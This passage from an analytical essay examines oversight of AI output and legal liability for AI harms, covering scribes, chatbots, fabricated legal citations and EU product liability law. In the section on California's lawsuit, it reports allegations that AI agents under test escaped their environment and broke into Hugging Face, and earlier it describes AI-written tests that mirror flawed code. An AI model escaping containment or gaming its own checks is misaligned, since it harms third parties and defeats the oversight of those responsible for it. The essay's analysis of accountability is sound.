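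Calibration is also fragile. When two AI models graded how serious each missing fact was, their agreement was barely better than chance until the researchers gave them written criteria. An independent clinician later applied the same criteria to 12 findings from the census and gave the same grade in nine cases and a neighbouring grade in three. But thresholds the researchers had set on their own notes didn't carry over to notes from commercial scribes. A hospital would have to calibrate a judge on its own notes and recalibrate it whenever the scribe's model or the judge's changed.

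Adding more AI reviewers helps less than it seems to. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same point 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers and 5.1% for a human and an AI. An AI reviewer is therefore a useful addition to a human panel because it notices different things, but three AI reviewers provide much less than three independent opinions.

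A similar problem arises when AI both does the work and writes the test for it. Safaei Pour and colleagues analysed forum posts in which developers complained that AI-written tests often followed the same logic as the code they were meant to check. Such a test passes even when the code rests on a wrong assumption. A scribe vendor that used one model both to draft notes and to judge them would run the same risk.

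### Moving up a level, or losing the knowledge

Optimists think people should stop reading every output and instead examine a sample closely, set limits on what agents may do, and handle exceptions, because this work remains manageable at high volume. This corresponds to the systemic oversight that Gaube and colleagues describe.

A team of fixed size can keep measuring quality as volume grows by checking random samples. If a sample of 300 outputs contains no faults, the true fault rate is probably below 1%, whether the system produced 20,000 outputs or two million. Correcting an AI scribe's instructions once might also prevent more medication errors than a year of correcting individual notes.

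Sampling is much worse at catching rare disasters. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 outputs has about a 3% chance of appearing in a sample of 300, yet at a million outputs a month it would happen about a hundred times. Those cases need fixed limits, such as one that prevents an agent from deleting a live database whether or not anyone is watching.

Pessimists reply that people learn to judge work by doing it and reading it. He et al. note that code review spreads knowledge among engineers as well as catching defects, and that by April 2026 nobody was reviewing about a third of the changes at the company they studied. They also cite research suggesting that sustained reliance on AI can erode the skills people need to evaluate and debug its output. Leaving people only the exceptions may make this worse, because they get less and less practice on the ordinary work that helps them recognise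 what is strange.

This is probably more serious when the overseers no longer do the underlying job. A doctor who samples an AI scribe's notes still takes histories from patients every day and knows what a good account of chest pain contains. An engineer who has barely written or read a program's code for a year is less able to judge an agent's request to change it. The engineer could do some tasks by hand, but a company with an ambitious output target would be tempted to count those hours as waste.

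The rising rate of interruptions at Anthropic fits the optimists' account, and the thinner reviews at He's company fit the pessimists'. But both are measures of activity, and neither study tested what overseers knew before and after they gave up reading everything.

### What to measure

Lijo proposes auditing finished work after the reviewer has released it, without telling the auditor which method produced it. This measures the time saved and the extra faults that escaped, which together show how long a fault can take to fix before the saving disappears. If a tool saves 18 minutes a task and lets through three extra faults per hundred tasks, it is worth using only if a fault takes less than 600 minutes to fix. A clinic might accept that trade-off when the fault is a clumsy heading but not when it is a wrong drug.

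A company with many similar projects could use such audits to compare the two approaches. It would randomly assign some projects to human review of every change, and the rest to sampling, fixed limits and an AI judge that passes exceptions to people. It would then double the volume of work twice while keeping the number of reviewers the same. If 5% of finished changes contained a serious fault under one approach and 3% under the other, auditors would need to examine about 1,500 changes from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more in practice, because changes by the same team tend to have similar faults.

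The trial would have to last at least a year to show whether people lose knowledge. Every quarter, the overseers in both groups would look for planted faults without AI help. They would also do a drill in which they halt an agent, explain what it had been doing and finish the task by hand.

Optimists would expect the sampling group to let fewer faults through as volume rose and to do as well in the last drill as in the first. If its members found fewer planted faults each quarter while the other group held steady, the pessimists would be right that sampling doesn't preserve engineers' knowledge, even if the finished work still looked fine. If both groups got worse, reading every change at speed wouldn't preserve that knowledge either, and the company would have to give its engineers regular work without AI.

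## Whether responsibility reaches those who could have prevented the harm

Some faults will get past any oversight arrangement and harm people. The case for holding organisations responsible depends on liability falling on whoever could have prevented that harm, rather than on a moral crumple zone such as the doctor who signed the note. So far, courts have mostly held the business or professional who used the AI system responsible. That was often the right party, but few claims have reached anyone further up the accountability chain.

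### An airline pays for its chatbot's answer

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to the chatbot's answer, passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, but another page of the website ruled this out. Moffatt spent C$1,630.36 on two flights, and the airline refused a partial refund.

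In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages (Rivers, 2024). Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" and rejected the idea because a chatbot is just part of a company's website.

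Rivers also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. This reasoning could count against companies that rely on a notice telling users to verify important information, although Air Canada's chatbot doesn't appear to have had one. The airline offered no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so Rivers assumed that the evidence wouldn't have helped its case and accepted Moffatt's figure.

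Air Canada had to pay, and it was the right party to hold responsible because it harmed the customer and could have corrected the chatbot. The precedent is weak, though, because the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. Air Canada also never explained how the chatbot worked, so it may not have used generative AI.

It also took Moffatt 15 months to recover a small sum, and most people would probably have given up. Suppose 1,000 customers each lose C$650 to the same wrong answer and ten of them win a case like Moffatt's. The company pays about C$8,000 for a fault that cost its customers C$650,000. Testing the chatbot properly may cost more than C$8,000.

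### Lawyers who filed invented cases

Courts have far more experience with lawyers who file AI-generated text without checking it. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that courts worldwide have issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material fabricated by AI. The count comes from a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. Most of the decisions involve people representing themselves. Charlotin generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material, so the count omits errors that nobody noticed.

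A Delaware dispute over legal fees shows how a court can divide responsibility between a lawyer and a firm. In January 2026 the plaintiffs' side filed a brief containing fabricated quotations and legal propositions. After the other side pointed them out, the plaintiffs' side filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

Will (2026), the judge in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, wrote in July that a lawyer's signature certifies a reasonable inquiry into the law, and that a lawyer cannot delegate this duty to a paralegal or an AI program. Under the court's rules, a law firm shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional. Will therefore ordered both the lawyer who signed and the firm, Richards, Layton & Finger, to explain why the court should not sanction them.

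According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Will ordered the lawyer in November to pay $2,500 personally and did not penalize the firm. The lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a pilot of the search tool that helped draft the brief. He had left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal and filed the brief without verifying them himself.

The lawyer chose the tool, knew its weaknesses better than most of his colleagues and could have looked up every case, so this is far from a moral crumple zone. The errors mainly harmed the opposing side, who had to find them, and the court. The plaintiffs still won the underlying dispute.

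It is harder to say whether the firm should have escaped responsibility. It had a policy requiring experienced lawyers to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed training on AI ethics. Will treated these safeguards as exceptional circumstances. That seems fair to a firm that had made a real effort, but it also shows other firms that a policy and a training record can protect them even when neither prevents the error. A court could also require, for example, evidence that the firm had checked whether its lawyers followed the policy.

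In other cases the client had the most to lose. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York judge who had imposed case-terminating sanctions over false citations. Such sanctions can make a client lose because of what the lawyer filed. The judge later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the problem, not to the client. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that the state's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT invented police testimony. A fine does not compensate the client.

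None of these rulings made an AI company pay, which is reasonable when the lawyer could easily have looked up whether a cited case existed in public court records. A doctor checking an AI scribe's draft often has nothing as reliable to compare it with, so courts shouldn't hold doctors to the same rule as lawyers without asking what the hospital gave them to check against.

### Deloitte's refund and the NHS notice

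In 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to repay a government department the final instalment of its fee, on a contract worth about A$440,000, for a report containing invented references. The report was an assurance review of the system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited publications that didn't exist. The corrected version also removed an invented quotation from a court judgment and disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI model.

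Deloitte could have checked the references, and it refunded part of its fee, so responsibility again reached a party that could have prevented the harm. But Deloitte kept most of the money, and the refund depended on an outsider who happened to know the field. The department had also accepted and published the report without finding the errors. It said the corrections did not affect the recommendations, but a reader who finds invented evidence in an assurance report has good reason to doubt the rest of it.

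NHS England has tried to settle responsibility for AI scribes before a claim arises. In June 2025 it warned that clinicians were using products that didn't meet its standards, and it placed liability for their use on the deploying organisation or the individual clinician.

This makes sense for a hospital that knowingly buys a non-compliant scribe, or a doctor who installs one on a private phone. It makes less sense for a doctor who uses whatever the hospital provides and has no practical way to check the vendor's safety case. The vendor may not even have written one, though the law requires it to. A notice can't settle liability in advance, because a court would still apply the ordinary law of negligence, under which English employers are usually liable for their employees' mistakes.

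The money may not come from the hospital's own budget either, because NHS trusts pay into a shared scheme that covers clinical negligence claims. Injured patients can rely on the scheme to pay, but it also spreads the cost of one trust's careless purchase across many others.

### California's case against OpenAI

California is trying to hold a developer directly responsible, and sued OpenAI in November 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had got out of their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint describes an attack by about 700 agents lasting roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

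The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that it ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and obstructed the state's investigation. The state says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents.

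OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the company said it had published a technical report and a separate independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI also promised to keep working with the attorney general on safety standards for the whole industry. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

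If the state proves its case, responsibility will match the ability to prevent the harm unusually closely. OpenAI built the models, ran the test and designed the environment, so there was no intermediary, such as a hospital or doctor, to blame. Similar problems at other laboratories might show that the risk is hard to control, but they also suggest that OpenAI had reason to expect it.

The complaint relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights a community shares. The state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, the return of improperly obtained money, the surrender of related profits, and penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If the court counted a million misleading statements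 to users, the penalties could reach $5 billion. The court orders may matter more than the penalties, because they could change how the company tests its models. Hugging Face and its customers might still need to sue separately to recover their own losses.

Florida has sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as well as the company. The claims listed in ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* include negligence and strict liability. Strict liability doesn't require a claimant to prove that the defendant was careless.

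### When the responsible company cannot pay

Even a successful claim recovers little if the company responsible has no money. Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters and companions, faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors who used its app. In one, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that the app could count as a product for some of the claims. The judge also let claims proceed against Google, which the family accused of supplying part of the technology. In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle that case and several others.

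Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In early December a buyer bid just over $32 million for the platform, subject to court approval. The company said the service would keep running.

In a US bankruptcy, the costs of the case and lenders with security over the company's assets come first. People with injury claims usually share what is left with other unsecured creditors. If lenders and costs took $20 million of a $32 million sale and the remaining claims came to $60 million, each claimant would receive 20 cents on the dollar unless the company's insurance paid more. (Apart from the sale price, these figures are invented.) The buyer in such a sale usually acquires the business free of its old debts, so a product can outlast the company responsible for it.

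This gives claimants a strong reason to sue a richer supplier further up the chain, whether or not that supplier could have prevented the harm. It also gives a hospital a reason to ask about a scribe vendor's insurance. A small vendor's promise to cover all losses could be worth less than a capped promise backed by a large insurance policy.

### The law that decides where a claim lands

The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, will give people in the European Union a stronger claim against software companies. Member states must apply it by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which was written for physical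 goods.

The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning after sale. A company also remains responsible for defects in updates under its control, so a scribe vendor could not defend itself by showing that last year's version was safe.

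A patient can't easily find a defect in a language model, and the directive responds to this in two ways. A claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. Courts can protect trade secrets while doing so. The directive also tells courts to make certain presumptions, which the company can try to rebut:

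- The product was defective if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- The defect caused the damage if the damage is of a kind that typically follows from such a defect.
- Either or both are presumed if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, and the claimant shows that the defect or the causal link is likely.

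These rules resemble Rivers's reasoning about the missing fare, and Cockburn's proposal that missing evidence should count against an operator or supplier.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to some property and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It would not have helped Moffatt, who lost only money, or a jobseeker rejected by a biased system. It applies to manufacturers and certain others who supply or modify a product, but not to a hospital that simply uses one.

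A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, including claims against deployers. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and what the system produced. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement. Claims against a hospital for careless use of AI therefore still depend on each country's law.

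Companies can largely decide by contract how to divide the cost of compensation among themselves, but they cannot use a contract to limit what they owe an injured person under the Product Liability Directive. These contracts commonly cap what a supplier must pay or include an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's losses.

### One patient's claim against a scribe

Suppose a hospital in an EU country installs an AI scribe in January 2027. A doctor prescribes hydralazine for a patient's high blood pressure, but the draft note names hydroxyzine instead. The doctor signs the note five seconds after opening it. At the next visit, another doctor relies on the note and renews the wrong drug. The patient's blood pressure goes untreated, and the patient has a stroke. The losses come to €600,000.

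The patient first has to find out that a scribe was involved, because the note carries only the doctor's name. If the hospital has deleted the recording by then, the pharmacy's record of the first prescription is the best evidence of what the doctor chose.

The claim against the hospital depends on the doctor's carelessness. The five-second signature is strong evidence of that, and the hospital is responsible for the doctor it employs. The patient's lawyer may not need to understand language models to make this claim.

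The claim against the scribe company depends on whether its software was defective. The patient shows the court the prescription and the note, and the court orders the company to disclose its drug-name tests and fault reports. These records show that three other hospitals had already reported the same swap. The company replies that its instructions tell doctors to review every draft, so nobody is entitled to expect a draft without errors. The patient answers that it is foreseeable that busy doctors will skim the drafts. The company might also argue that a note is information, which the directive does not treat as a product, but the patient's complaint is about the software that wrote the note.

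It isn't clear who would win this argument. The presumption based on broken safety rules may not help the patient, since fewer mandatory rules apply to a scribe that falls outside medical device law. But if the court finds the scribe defective, the doctor's failure to check does not reduce what the company owes the patient. The patient could also sue the developer of the language model as the maker of a defective component. The developer would probably reply that guessing at unclear words isn't a defect in a general-purpose model.

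If both the hospital and the scribe company are liable, the patient can usually recover the full amount from either. Who ends up paying then depends on whom the patient sues and on the contract between them:

| Route | Hospital pays | Scribe company pays |
|---|---|---|
| Patient sues the hospital; the contract caps the company's share at €40,000 | €560,000 | €40,000 |
| Patient sues the company; it recovers nothing from the hospital | €0 | €600,000 |
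| Patient sues the company; the hospital has agreed to indemnify it | €600,000 | €0 |

National law might not enforce every such indemnity. The outcome in the top row is probably the most likely, because the claim against the hospital is the easiest to prove. The company that knew about the swap and could have fixed it for every customer would then pay about 7% of the loss. If the hospital had checked the contract before signing, it could have asked that the cap exclude faults the company already knew about.

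An English patient could not use the new directive. The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 is based on the older European rules, and it is unsettled whether software alone counts as a product under the Act.

### Whether liability changes conduct beforehand

Holding the right party responsible helps prevent harm only if it makes that party more careful. At first glance, sanctions against lawyers for citing fictitious cases don't seem to have had that effect. Charlotin's database held 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It passed 2,000 less than eleven months later, although courts had been punishing lawyers since 2023. In Canada, Law360 Canada found seven decisions flagging fictitious citations in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 24 in the first ten weeks of 2026.

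But the number of lawyers and litigants using AI also grew. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If use tripled while decisions doubled, the average user would have become more careful. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned what to look for. Most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, who may never have heard of the sanctions and have no licence to lose.

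*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies and found that most showed no association between greater liability risk and better care. Two likely reasons are that insurance pays most claims and that few injured patients make one. *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (Localio, Lawthers and colleagues, 1991) found that fewer than 2% of negligent injuries in New York hospitals led to a claim. These findings give little reason to expect that the threat of a lawsuit will make doctors read an AI scribe's drafts more carefully.

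Suppliers may respond more strongly, but not always by making their products safer. Around 1990 the maker of a jaw implant went bankrupt, and injured patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the plastic. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, found that the increased risk to suppliers caused a large fall in new patents for medical implants. Large suppliers had found it safer to leave this small market. A language model developer that faced unlimited claims over scribes might similarly prohibit medical use in its terms, so that vendors would have to use a worse model.

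Insurers could influence conduct by charging less for systems that pass good tests, but some are withdrawing cover instead. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A vendor without cover has more to lose from a fault but is less likely to be able to compensate anyone it harms. AIUC, the company that certifies AI agents, instead links its certificate to insurance. This is promising because the insurer loses money if the tests miss too much, but there is little public claims data to show whether certified agents cause fewer losses.

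Procurement can put pressure on vendors faster than a lawsuit can. Supply Ontario changed its rules on security reports and minimum scores after an audit, without waiting for a patient to sue. A buyer that refuses to pay for an untested scribe affects the vendor immediately, whereas the patient in the worked claim might wait years for a judgment.

### What would settle it

Researchers could use the new Product Liability Directive to test whether liability makes vendors more careful. They could compare scribe vendors that sell mainly in the EU with similar vendors that sell mainly elsewhere, from before the directive applies in December 2026 until the AI Act's first high-risk duties start a year later. They would record whether each vendor tests drug names before changing its model, warns customers about the change, and tells other hospitals about a reported fault. Vendors' records of past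 releases could supply the data from before the directive applies.

If 40% of vendors in one group tested every update and 60% did in the other, researchers would need about 97 vendors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. There may not be that many scribe vendors, so the study might have to include vendors of other medical software. Vendors that sell the same product everywhere would make the difference harder to detect, since safety improvements made for Europe would also reach customers elsewhere.

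A register of closed claims would show whether responsibility reaches those who could have prevented the harm. Settlements are often confidential, so insurers and public indemnity schemes would have to supply the records with names removed. For each claim, an independent panel would decide who could have prevented the harm at reasonable cost, without knowing who had paid. Researchers would then compare the panel's decision with the share of the loss each party bore after caps, indemnities and insurance.

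If vendors could have prevented most of the harm but hospitals paid most of the costs, legislators would have good reason to restrict caps on liability for known faults. If vendors already paid the costs and still released untested updates, higher damages alone would be unlikely to help, and regulators would have to require the tests.
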